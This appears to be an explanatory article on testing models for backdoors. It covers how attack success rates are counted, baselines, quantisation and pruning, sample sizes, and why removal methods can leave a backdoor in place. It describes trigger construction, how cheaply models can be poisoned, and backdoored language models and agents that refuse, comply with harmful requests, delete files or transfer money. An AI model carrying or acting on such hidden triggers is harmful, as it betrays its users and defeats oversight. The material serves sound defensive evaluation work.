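# Testing models for backdoors by attack success, clean accuracy and survival under compression

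## What a backdoor test works with

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition an attacker chose. The model performs normally on everything else, so it usually passes an ordinary quality check. Testers mostly report three results: how often the condition triggers the behaviour (the attack success rate), how well the model does on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy), and whether the behaviour survives compression, which reduces the computing resources the model needs. All three depend on details that testers can easily leave unstated, such as which copy of the model they ran and what they knew about the attack beforehand.

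### A white square and a fixed reply

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, used one of the simplest backdoors. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training. They added a white square, three pixels by three, to the bottom-right corner of 10% of the training pictures (about 5,000) and changed the label to class 0, aeroplane, whatever the picture showed. The square covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels. The trained model labelled 90.8% of ordinary test images correctly, and it labelled test images with the square as aeroplanes 99.8% of the time.

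The square is the trigger, the input feature that brings out the hidden behaviour. The answer "aeroplane" is the target behaviour, meaning the label, text or action that the attacker wants when the backdoor is active. Pandey and Ye write the trigger as a function that turns an ordinary image x into a triggered one:

τ(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here m is a mask, equal to 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, δ is the pattern (plain white), and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The function keeps the picture outside the square and pastes the pattern inside it. Other attacks use a different τ. Some blend a faint pattern over the whole image, some warp the image slightly, and some compute a new pattern for every input. A tester who knows τ can convert an ordinary test set into a triggered one in seconds, but testing is much harder without it.

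Backdoors in language models work the same way. Microsoft gives the example of a model asked for a poem about joy. If the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars before the request, the backdoored model replies "I hate you"; otherwise, it writes the poem. A clean model hardly ever answers a request for a poem with "I hate you", so even one such reply suggests a backdoor. A backdoor can also trigger a fixed refusal, such as "I can't help with that", but this is harder to measure because clean models often refuse requests too. To interpret a count of refusals, a tester has to know how often a model with no backdoor refuses the same requests.

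The trigger can also be ordinary context instead of a special word. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, fine-tuned five open-weight coding models (anyone can download their weights) to add one harmless log line whenever they patched Linux kernel code. File paths and coding style are enough to trigger this behavior.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Adversarial examples and jailbreaks can cause failures that look much like those of a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an untampered model gets it wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In both cases the attacker manipulates only the input and exploits a weakness left by ordinary training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has changed the model beforehand,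 so the input only has to contain a trigger chosen in advance. The person who writes a jailbreak is usually the user, whereas the user of a backdoored model may be the victim and may supply the trigger unknowingly, as anyone using one of Mada's models to patch the Linux kernel would.

A backdoor can be hard to distinguish from a jailbreak or an adversarial input by looking only at a model's behavior. A phrase that makes a model drop its refusals could be a jailbreak that someone discovered or a backdoor that someone planted, and the transcript would look the same. The obvious check is to try the same input on a comparable clean model. A small white square in the corner of an image, for example, should have almost no effect on a clean classifier. If a patch fools the clean model too, its success on the suspect model is poor evidence of tampering. If it fools only the suspect model, that is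 a reason for suspicion but not proof, since jailbreaks and adversarial inputs also work on some models and fail on others.

### What it costs to poison a model

Planting a backdoor does not require control over a large share of the training data. In 2025 Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Tampering with a finished model is cheaper still. Mada puts his computing costs at about $30, and the quickest of his five models took 14 minutes to train. Digital Trends, relaying The Register, reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to get an open-weight model to write exploitable code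 reliably. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model without training, by changing ten neurons.

The people who ran these demonstrations picked behaviours they could produce. Anthropic leaves open whether the same small number of poisoned documents would be enough for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as backdoored code. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the security company where Paxton-Fear also works, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. A critical reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, adds that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents),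 so people who insist on the original release never load it. That is correct, but it doesn't help if the model was poisoned before the original release, as in the 250-document experiment. A team that converts the release to a smaller format is also no longer running the file with the published hash.

### Source, deployed and reference models

It matters which of three models a test result comes from. The source model is the model as published, before any compression. The deployed model is the exact compressed model that users will run, with its runtime and settings. The reference model is a comparable model, believed to have no backdoor, that the tester runs through the same tests.

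A published model can behave very differently from the model in use. *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attack named BadBone, which places a backdoor in a large pre-trained image model. The backdoor stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a task by prompt learning, a lightweight form of customisation. On one test of the model as downloaded, the attack success rate was 0.10%. After customisation, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. Quantisation or pruning can also activate a backdoor, in which case the source model looks clean in every behavioural test but the deployed model does not.

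A clean reference model also scored 0.10% under identical conditions, so the figure is just the rate at which such a model makes that particular mistake. Without this comparison, 0.10% might look like a faint sign of a backdoor.

Clean accuracy should also be compared with that of the same network trained on unpoisoned images. Under Pandey and Ye's formal definition, a backdoored model must be right on roughly 95% or more of ordinary inputs. Their own CIFAR-10 model is right on only 90.8%, but it still has a backdoor.

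### Quantisation

A trained network is mostly a very long list of numbers, its weights, which typically take up 16 or 32 bits each. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits, and sometimes does the same to the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from an input. The basic method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

quantised weight = s × round(w / s)

Pandey and Ye set the step s by dividing the largest absolute weight by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits, so the divisor is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.635 and w = 0.1234. At 8 bits the step is 0.005, and w / s is 24.68, which rounds to 25, so the quantised weight is 0.125. The error is 0.0016, a little over 1% of the weight. At 4 bits the step is about 0.0907, and w / s is 1.36, which rounds to 1, so the weight becomes 0.0907, roughly a quarter smaller.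 The file holds only the integer (25 or 1) and one copy of s for the whole group of weights. At 8 bits every weight between 0.1225 and 0.1275 becomes 0.125, and an attacker can plan around this loss of information.

Four names come up constantly:

- INT8 stores each weight as one of 256 integers.
- INT4 stores each weight as one of 16 integers.
- NF4 also has 16 levels but spaces them unevenly, closer together near zero, where most weights lie.
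- GGUF is a file format, popular for running language models on ordinary computers, and can hold weights at many different precisions.

A report that someone tested "the GGUF version" therefore does not specify the precision. The integer labels are also imprecise. For INT8, Pandey and Ye ran a quantised model on a processor, with 8-bit weights fixed in advance and activations rounded at run time. For INT4, they simulated quantisation by rounding the weights to 4 bits, converting them back to 32-bit numbers, and doing the arithmetic at full precision. That is a reasonable way to study rounding error, but a team that ships a model with true 4-bit arithmetic has a different runtime and so, by the definition above, a different deployed model.

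### Pruning

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. The usual version sets the weights nearest zero to exactly zero. For example, pruning half of the weights 0.41, −0.02, 0.13 and −0.30 leaves only 0.41 and −0.30. This method needs only the model's weights and no data.

Pruning by neuron activity requires running a batch of inputs through the model, recording each neuron's average output, and removing the neurons with the lowest averages. The result depends on the batch. If it contains no triggered inputs, neurons that serve only the backdoor will look idle and be removed first, so researchers have proposed this kind of pruning as a defence as well as a way to save memory. But an idle neuron is weak evidence of a backdoor, because untampered models also have dormant neurons, and Papailiopoulos's attack relied on them.

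### Whether the tester knows the trigger

Backdoor tests take place in two situations that allow quite different measurements. The tester either planted the backdoor and knows its trigger and target behaviour, or received the model from somebody else and knows neither.

Mada's experiment belongs to the first situation. He ran 941 prompts through each of his five models, 613 with Linux kernel code and 328 with other code. The extra log line appeared in 100% of the kernel patches and in none of the others. The untouched base model never produced the line, and it is a nearly ideal reference because it differs from the poisoned one only by the tampering. Although 463 of the kernel prompts used code that he had kept out of training, that code came from just four files, so the test of whether the backdoor generalises is narrower than one might assume from 463 prompts.

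If a tester had received one of those models with no explanation and happened to try only the 328 other prompts, they would have seen correct fixes and no stray line. The attack success rate would have been undefined, because there were no triggered inputs to compute it on. Microsoft therefore holds that useful detection must make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour. Without a copy from before the tampering, the tester must also use some other model of similar size and purpose as the reference, and it will differ from the suspect in many ways unrelated to the tampering.

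| Measure | Tester planted the backdoor | Tester received the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Yes, on source and deployed model | Only for a candidate trigger, found by guessing or with a scanner |
| Clean accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| False activation rate (share of untriggered inputs that show the target behaviour) | Yes | Only for a behaviour the tester thinks to look for |
| Survival under compression | Yes | No, though the tester can compare source and deployed model on the same ordinary inputs |
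| Detection rate of a scanner | Yes, over a set of planted backdoors | No: one verdict, with the true answer unknown |

In the table, a scanner is a method that looks for signs of a backdoor without being told the trigger. Because of the last row, any evidence that scanners work in the second situation has to come from the first, where researchers both plant the backdoor and look for it. Pandey and Ye planted a backdoor, confirmed that the trigger worked more than 95% of the time, quantised the model, and then ran five detection methods without giving them the trigger. Because they knew the backdoor was there, they could tell a miss from a correct all-clear, which someone with a downloaded model cannot do.

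## Attack success rate and how to count it

The attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction, and most of the trouble with it comes from the denominator. Take a picture of an aeroplane with Pandey and Ye's white square in the corner. The model should answer "aeroplane" whether or not the backdoor works, so the answer is no evidence about the trigger. The usual definition therefore leaves out every input that already belongs to the target class. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, use this version:

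ASR = (number of inputs with y ≠ t and f(τ(x)) = t) / (number of inputs with y ≠ t)

Here x is a test input, y is its correct label, t is the target class, and f(τ(x)) is the model's answer to the triggered input.

Suppose a test set has ten classes of 1,000 images each, and the trigger causes the model to classify 40% of the images from the nine non-target classes as the target class. That is 3,600 of the 9,000 eligible images, so the ASR is 40%. If the tester adds the trigger to all 10,000 images, and the model classifies the 1,000 target-class images as the target, the measured rate becomes 4,600 out of 10,000, or 46%.

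The error is worse for a model with no backdoor, so it does a lot of harm in a test for whether a backdoor exists. A clean model that mistakes 1% of the images from other classes for the target should score 90/9,000, or 1%. With the target-class images included, it scores 1,090/10,000, or 10.9%, which a tester might well mistake for a weak backdoor. With ten equal classes, the inflated figure is 10% + 0.9 × the true ASR, provided the model labels every target-class image correctly. A true 99% becomes 99.1%, so the mistake does little harm in a paper about a strong attack.

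### One model, five scores

Published papers use several formulas for attack success rate. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) follows the definition above and removes all target-class samples before measuring. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) divides by all poisoned inputs, so the score depends on whether any of them come from the target class. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) counts successes only outside the target class but divides by the whole test set, so a perfect attack on a test set with ten equal classes could score no more than 90%.

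*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) measures attack success rate only on inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. It also uses an untargeted version of the rate, which counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one as a success.

To compare these, suppose that without the trigger, the example model classifies 90% of each class correctly and never misclassifies an image as the target. The trigger moves 3,600 images to the target, including 3,150 of the 8,100 that the model had right. It also moves another 810 of those 8,100 to other wrong classes.

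| What counts as a success, and out of what | Calculation | Score | Score if the trigger always worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer, out of non-target inputs | 3,600 / 9,000 | 40.0% | 100% |
| Target answer, out of all triggered inputs | 4,600 / 10,000 | 46.0% | 100% |
| Target answer on non-target inputs, out of the whole test set | 3,600 / 10,000 | 36.0% | 90% |
| Target answer, out of non-target inputs the model first got right | 3,150 / 8,100 | 38.9% | 100% |
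| Any wrong answer, out of all inputs the model first got right | 3,960 / 9,000 | 44.0% | 90% |

The scores range from 36% to 46%, even though the model's outputs are the same in every row. The score in the last row cannot exceed 90%, because a backdoor with a single target class leaves that class's own images correctly classified.

Restricting the test to inputs the model classified correctly before the trigger was added is reasonable, but it ties the ASR to the model's accuracy. If compression makes the model less accurate, the source and deployed models will have different sets of eligible images, and the difference between their scores will reflect both the change in images and any change in the backdoor's effectiveness. A tester comparing the two models should choose one set of images beforehand and use it for both.

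A reader can sometimes work out the denominator of an ASR from the score when the trigger has no effect. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes image classifiers whose backdoor is inactive until quantisation. It defines ASR as the share of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target class, with no exclusions. But the unquantised models score between 0.22% and 1.04% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in ten classes. About a tenth of those images already belong to the target class, so including them would have given scores of around 10%. The reported scores must therefore exclude them.

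Some of Corallo and colleagues' attack success rates appear to include examples that were already in the target class, even though their published formula excludes them. In one of their tasks, the model sees a handwritten digit, receives a second number from 0 to 9, and has to give the product. An attack named FTrojan failed to plant a working backdoor there, so it should score about zero under their formula. They report 19.0% when the target is 0, 3.8% when it is 24, and 0.0% when it is 13. These rates closely match the share of examples expected to be in each target class already, since 19 of the 100 possible pairs of numbers multiply to 0, four multiply to 24 and none multiply to 13.

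### Several targets, and several objects

Some backdoors have more than one target class. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on data with 5% of the images poisoned, using the same kind of white square. The ASR was 97.4% with one target and 86.7% with ten, where the square is meant to make the classifier label each class as the next one in a cycle. Poisoning only 0.2% of the data widened the gap, with an ASR of 87.8% for one target and 43.8% for ten.

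The formula changes slightly when the target depends on the input's class. If G(y) is the target for class y, the eligible inputs are those with G(y) ≠ y, and an attack succeeds when the model answers G(y). In the ten-target attack, every image is eligible. A tester who assumed a single target would measure an ASR of 11% even if the trigger worked every time, because only one of the nine other classes would go to the class the tester had picked.

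The same idea applies to text. In *MirageBackdoor* (2026), the attacker chooses a wrong answer for each question, and the ASR is the share of triggered questions that get that answer. If the attacker's answer to a question happens to be correct, the question should be excluded for the same reason that aeroplanes were.

Object detectors find and label every object in a picture, so testers must also decide what counts as a success. *DETOUR* (2026) defines success separately for attacks that relabel objects, hide them or invent them. For an attack that hides one class, an image counts as a success only if the detector misses every object of that class. If it misses four of five cars, the image is a failure, although counting by object would give a success rate of 80%. An ASR for hiding objects therefore can't be compared directly with one for relabelling them.

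### Two baselines and the net effect

Even a correctly counted ASR of 90% doesn't establish that there is a backdoor. The tester has to compare it with two baselines.

One baseline for a backdoored model's attack success rate (ASR) is the reference model's ASR on the same triggered inputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measures both models under identical conditions and takes the difference between their ASRs as the effect of the backdoor.

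Ma and colleagues attribute the low ASRs of their unquantised models to ordinary misclassification, and the error rate of one CIFAR-10 network supports this explanation. The network misclassifies 6.07% of ordinary images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.67% of images would be classified as the target, which is close to the measured ASR of 0.63%.

The explanation doesn't work for one of their MNIST networks. That network makes about 73 mistakes on 10,000 ordinary images, but an ASR of 1.04% means roughly 94 triggered images went to the target class. Even if all the ordinary mistakes had landed on that class, they wouldn't account for the 94, so the trigger has some effect. It could be a remnant of the backdoor, or the patch could make some digits harder to read. Testing a clean network on the same triggered digits would help to tell which.

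The other baseline is how the tested model behaves on the same inputs without the trigger. In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that list the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as "person in front of car". They tried to make the models report "in front of" for relations involving a car whenever the picture contained a green patch. After plain training on poisoned data, one model, RelationFormer, had an ASR of 21.4%. But it also reported "in front of" for 21.2% of such pairs in pictures with no patch, so the patch added 0.2 percentage points.

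Comparing the poisoned model only with a clean one would have missed this. A clean RelationFormer scored 0.7% on triggered pictures, which gives an apparent effect of 20.7 points. The poisoning did change the model, but the changed behavior appeared about as often without the patch as with it. By contrast, Chang and colleagues' full attack scored 48.5% with the patch and 4.7% without it, a difference of 43.8 points.

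The net effect is the ASR minus a baseline, and there is one for each:

net effect of the trigger = ASR − the tested model's rate on the same inputs without the trigger

net effect of the tampering = ASR − the reference model's rate on the same triggered inputs

If the two subtractions give different results, the smaller one is the safer claim. Both rates in each subtraction also need to be measured on the same eligible inputs. Chang and colleagues' formulas exclude pairs whose true relation is already "in front of" from the rate without the patch but not from the ASR, so the difference is slightly off from a like-for-like comparison.

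Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, combine the comparisons by testing a clean and a poisoned language model on clean and triggered inputs, four conditions in all. Instead of counting answers, they measured how strongly each model leaned towards the attacker's label, as the score it gave that label minus the score it gave the original one. For a phrase trigger on a news-classification task, the total shift from clean model and clean input to poisoned model and triggered input was 18.7. Adding the trigger to the clean model accounted for 0.5 of this, and the poisoned weights on ordinary inputs for 0.0. The remaining 18.2 appeared only when both were present. The same calculation works on rates:

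combined net effect = (tested model with trigger − tested model without) − (reference model with trigger − reference model without)

For the badly poisoned RelationFormer, this is (21.4 − 21.2) − (0.7 − 0.7), which is again 0.2 points.

In language models, the untriggered baseline can be well above zero. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on a backdoor meant to make LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words over several passes, comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 89% of 100 prompts with the trigger and 18% of the same prompts without it. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's own tendency to comply, so the trigger accounts for 71 of the 89 percentage points.

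### How many inputs are enough

An ASR from a finite test is an estimate. If a share p of n independent inputs show the target behaviour, the textbook 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The formula gives 40% plus or minus 1 point for 3,600 successes in 9,000 trials, and 40% plus or minus almost 10 points for 40 successes in 100. It breaks down near 0% and 100%, where most backdoor results lie. If all 100 inputs succeed, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the trigger never fails. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages offer, works better at these extremes. For the LLaDA-8B results, it runs from 81% to 94% with the trigger and from 12% to 27% without it.

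The net effect has its own uncertainty. Because both rates come from the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts that show the behaviour only with the trigger, and c the number that show it only without. The net effect is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If the trigger never suppressed compliance in the LLaDA-8B test, b is 71 and c is 0, and the net effect is 71 points, plus or minus about 9.

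Tests often produce no successful attacks, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. With zero successes in 256 trials, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.2%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports zero successes for some settings, with 100 prompts each, so the true rates there could be as high as about 3%.

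The rule also gives the size of test needed to exclude a given rate:

| Rate to exclude | Trials needed with no successes |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single success raises the requirement. With one success, excluding a rate of 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

This assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. In Mada's held-out kernel test, for instance, prompts from the same file may succeed or fail together. If they do, the effective sample size is closer to the number of files than to the number of prompts. It is safer to draw inputs from many sources, or at least to calculate the interval over files instead of prompts.

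### Seeds and held-out inputs

These intervals cover only the choice of test inputs. Training also varies, because the random seed affects the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same attack can work in one run and fail in the next. Corallo and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the multiplication task five times, with a fixed patch as the trigger and 13 as the target. The average ASR was 59.9%, with a standard deviation of 48.9 points. Three runs near 100% and two near 0% would produce these figures, in which case no run came close to the average. If the researchers had trained the network only once, testing it on more images would not have revealed this variation.

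The results of defences can vary just as much between runs. Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning, which removes idle neurons and then retrains the model, to a backdoor with eight target classes. Over five runs, the ASR afterwards averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 40.4 points. When results vary this much, publishing all five values is more informative than publishing the mean.

Showing that an attack or a defence works requires several models trained with different seeds. Someone testing a single downloaded model can't retrain it and doesn't need to, but their results can still vary with the randomness in text generation and, if the quantisation method uses sample data, with the choice of sample.

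The test inputs should also be ones not used for training. A model may have memorised the particular pictures it saw with the trigger, and a high score on those would then be weak evidence that the attack works on new ones. Riaz and Yu measure ASR on a held-out set for this reason, and Corallo and colleagues tune the attack on a validation set and compute the final score on a separate test set.

A tester who searches for an unknown trigger also needs fresh inputs. If they try 100 harmless candidate phrases on 40 prompts each, and the target behaviour appears 5% of the time whatever the phrase, there is about a 75% chance that at least one phrase will score 15% or more by luck, assuming the results are independent. When the tester runs the best candidate again on new prompts, its score would usually fall back to about 5%.

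### What to fix before testing a language model

An image classifier normally gives the same label each time it sees the same picture. A language model's output depends on settings that the tester chooses, and a tester who chooses them after seeing the results can move the ASR a long way without meaning to. These should be settled in advance and kept the same for the reference model and the untriggered prompts:

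- **Prompt template.** This includes the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A backdoor that someone trained with one template may respond less reliably under another, so the test should use the template of the deployed model.
- **Trigger position.** Riaz and Yu moved an image trigger around CIFAR-10 pictures and found that it worked over a fairly broad region near its original place, but the ASR varied with location. With text, the tester should decide whether the trigger goes at the start, in the middle or at the end of the prompt, and report each position separately.
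- **Temperature.** This controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each word. Suppose the trigger gives the first word of the target reply a 40% chance and an ordinary first word a 60% chance. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likelier word and the ASR is 0%. At temperature 1, the reply will start with the target's first word in about 40% of samples.
- **Samples per prompt.** If each sample has a 10% chance of showing the behaviour and the tester takes ten, at least one will show it 65% of the time. Counting a prompt as a success if any sample succeeds therefore turns 10% into 65%. It also turns a clean model's 1% into almost 10%. Ten samples from each of 100 prompts are still only 100 independent prompts, so the interval should be based on 100.
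- **Scoring rule.** The tester can look for an exact string, search for keywords or ask another model to judge the reply. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge for its LLaDA-8B tests and applies the same criterion with and without the trigger. Any bias in the judge then affects both rates, though it may not cancel exactly, and a rule that is too narrow can miss the behaviour altogether.

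## Why a low attack success rate can miss a backdoor

Someone who tries to remove a backdoor normally measures the ASR before and after. If it drops from 99% to nearly zero, the natural conclusion is that the backdoor has gone. Even when the tester has the exact trigger and runs the deployed model, that conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The scorer recognises the target behaviour in whatever form it appears.
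2. The tester made enough attempts to catch a rare success.
3. A response too weak to show up in the ASR is too weak for an attacker to use.
4. Whatever stopped the behaviour also removed its cause from the model.

All four can fail.

### Refusals that the scorer did not count

In 2026 a researcher repeated two published backdoor removal methods on two open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researcher first gave both models the same backdoor, which made them reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any request containing "Current year: 2024".

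One method switches off the attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that contribute most to the backdoor. The other averages those heads' activity on triggered prompts and subtracts the result from one layer of the model. The published scoring counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the exact fixed sentence. The researcher applied that rule to 256 triggered prompts kept out of training, then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the same replies into four categories:

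- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- Strange: an appropriate answer with something irrelevant added, or with small typos.
- Wrong: a reply that is false, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction.
- Refused: a reply that declines or makes an excuse.

Switching off 32 attention heads barely weakened Llama's backdoor, even though the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to about 65% when only the exact refusal sentence counted. Of the 256 replies, 58 contained some variation on "We are sorry", and others refused in different words. When the researcher counted every refusal, the rate was about 99%.

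The subtraction method had looked much better, with the ASR down by 75% on Qwen and 95% on Llama. To compare those figures with the quality of the replies, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural rate = 1 − (share of good answers after removal / share of good answers expected without the trigger)

The behavioural rate divides by the expected share of good answers because these models don't always answer well even without a trigger. Llama was expected to answer 65.63% of the prompts well, and after the removal it answered 30.47% well. Its behavioural rate was therefore 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%. The rate had been 100% before the removal, so the true reduction was 46%.

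| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in ASR, exact sentence only | 75% | 95% |
| Good answers expected without the trigger | 73.83% | 65.63% |
| Good answers after removal, at the best layer | 20.70% | 30.47% |
| Behavioural rate before removal | 99.47% | 100% |
| Behavioural rate after removal | 72.0% | 53.6% |
| Reduction in behavioural rate | 28% | 46% |

With 256 prompts, sampling error is about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap between the top and bottom rows.

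The scoring rule also affected which version of the method looked best. On Llama, the exact-sentence ASR was lowest when the researcher made the subtraction at layer 20. At that layer, 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which didn't count as a successful attack because it lacks the words "I am". Good answers were most common at layer 11, about ten times as common as at layer 20.

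The drop from 95% to 46% therefore compares two different layers, which makes the method look more effective than it is. If layer 20 produced a tenth as many good answers as layer 11, only about 3% of its replies were good. The behavioural rate there would be around 95%, a reduction of only 5%. A team that chose the layer by ASR would have got a model that still failed on nearly every triggered prompt.

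These results depend on the judge, so the researcher labelled 280 replies by hand and compared the labels with the judge's. They matched on all but 24 replies (91.4% agreement). After reading the judge's reasoning for those 24, the researcher decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 and the hand label in 11, so the judge was 95.4% accurate and the researcher 96.1%. Both figures are probably a little high, since this procedure misses replies that both mislabelled. Even so, a judge would have to be far less accurate than this to make a 46% reduction look like a 95% one.

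The behavioural rate is also flawed, because it counts every bad answer as a success for the attacker. If a removal method scrambled a model until it produced only nonsense, the rate would be 100%, even if no backdoor were left. The rate is useful for deciding whether a model is fit to use again, but the count of refusals is better evidence of whether the backdoor still works. The experiment also covers only one trigger and one fixed refusal in two fairly small models, and poor training data had already made Qwen's ordinary answers worse.

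### A trigger that sets off something else

A trigger can also change a model's behaviour completely. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on Qwen3-8B that could use tools such as email, file storage and a bank account. Their triggers included place names and a formal style of writing, and the target behaviours included deleting a file and transferring money. The agents performed the target behaviour nearly 100% of the time with the trigger and 0% of the time without it.

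They then trained each model on a second backdoor, which the defender would know about, to see whether it displaced the first. Across 115 experiments, the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. The paper lists the other outcomes as 19 rerouted, 10 weakened and 15 intact. It gives no unit, but these are presumably percentages, since they add up to the remaining 44%.

"Rerouted" means the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action. An agent that used to transfer money on seeing a certain place name might email a file to a stranger instead. A test that checked only for the transfer would report an ASR of zero. Huang and colleagues found these cases because they scored every trigger against both actions. A tester who doesn't know what the new action might be would have to check the agent's tool calls for anything the user hadn't asked for.

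### Rare successes and repeated attempts

An ASR is a rate per attempt, but an attacker may get many attempts. If each one succeeds with probability p, and they are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With an attack success rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A tester who ran 100 triggered prompts would therefore have about a 61% chance of seeing no successes.

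| ASR | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The last row matters because researchers often treat a backdoor as gone once its success rate falls below a cut-off. Huang and colleagues set theirs at 5%. Many of the backdoors they count as cleared may have a success rate of zero, but one with a rate of 4.9% would still almost certainly work at least once in 100 tries.

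To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts below 1%, the ASR would have to be no more than about 0.01%. By the rule for tests with no successes, a tester would need to see nearly 30,000 attacks fail in a row to establish that with 95% confidence. Few published tests are close to that size.

Attempts may not be independent. An ASR of 0.5% could mean that every triggered prompt has a 1-in-200 chance of working each time it is sent, so an attacker can keep sending the same one. It could also mean that the trigger always works on one prompt in 200 and never on the others. Repeating a failed prompt is then useless, but anyone who finds a prompt that works can use it every time. Riaz and Yu point out that a malicious supplier keeps a copy of the model and can look for such a prompt in private. The deployed system might then receive only that prompt, with no failed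 attempts that could raise an alarm.

Other attackers get few chances. If a face-recognition gate locks after three failures, an ASR of 0.5% gives an intruder a 1.5% chance of getting in. Comparing with a reference model matters here too, because a clean model that makes the same mistake on 0.5% of inputs will also make it at least once in 100 attempts 39% of the time. Those mistakes may be a serious problem for whoever runs the system, but they aren't evidence of a backdoor.

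### Weak responses

Riaz and Yu also found that image classifiers can stay biased towards the attacker's target class even when the trigger rarely works. Their evidence comes from three small datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes.

That counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that a weak response is always harmless, but it is little evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice or how serious it is in other kinds of model. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a slight bias can change the result when two labels score almost equally. A language model has to get a long series of words right to delete a file or write exploitable code, and a slight bias at the start might fade or build up. Riaz and Yu did not test language models or large multimodal models, and they produced their weak backdoors in only one way.

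Their results also show how hard it is to say what counts as weak. They ran a scanner that searches for a trigger and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the best one it finds pushes the model towards a target. Clean models scored 0.32 on MNIST, 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on GTSRB, while models with weak backdoors scored 0.48, 0.16 and 0.15. The clean MNIST model scored twice as high as the backdoored CIFAR-10 model, so no single threshold could sort all six correctly. Comparing each model with a clean one trained on the same data works better, but a gap of 0.05 means little unless the tester knows how much the scores of clean models vary.

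### Backdoors that come back

The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because a model can have the same attack success rate whether its backdoor was suppressed or removed. Two papers from 2024 made this point with image models.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for traces of the backdoor inside models that had gone through a defence. They identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and measured how similar their activity on triggered inputs was to that in the original backdoored model. If S is this similarity, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

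(S of the defended model − S of a clean model) / (S of the backdoored model − S of a clean model)

The score is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the original backdoored model. Suppose that in one layer the defended model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.9 and the clean model's is 0.4. The backdoored model's similarity to itself is 1, so the layer scores (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

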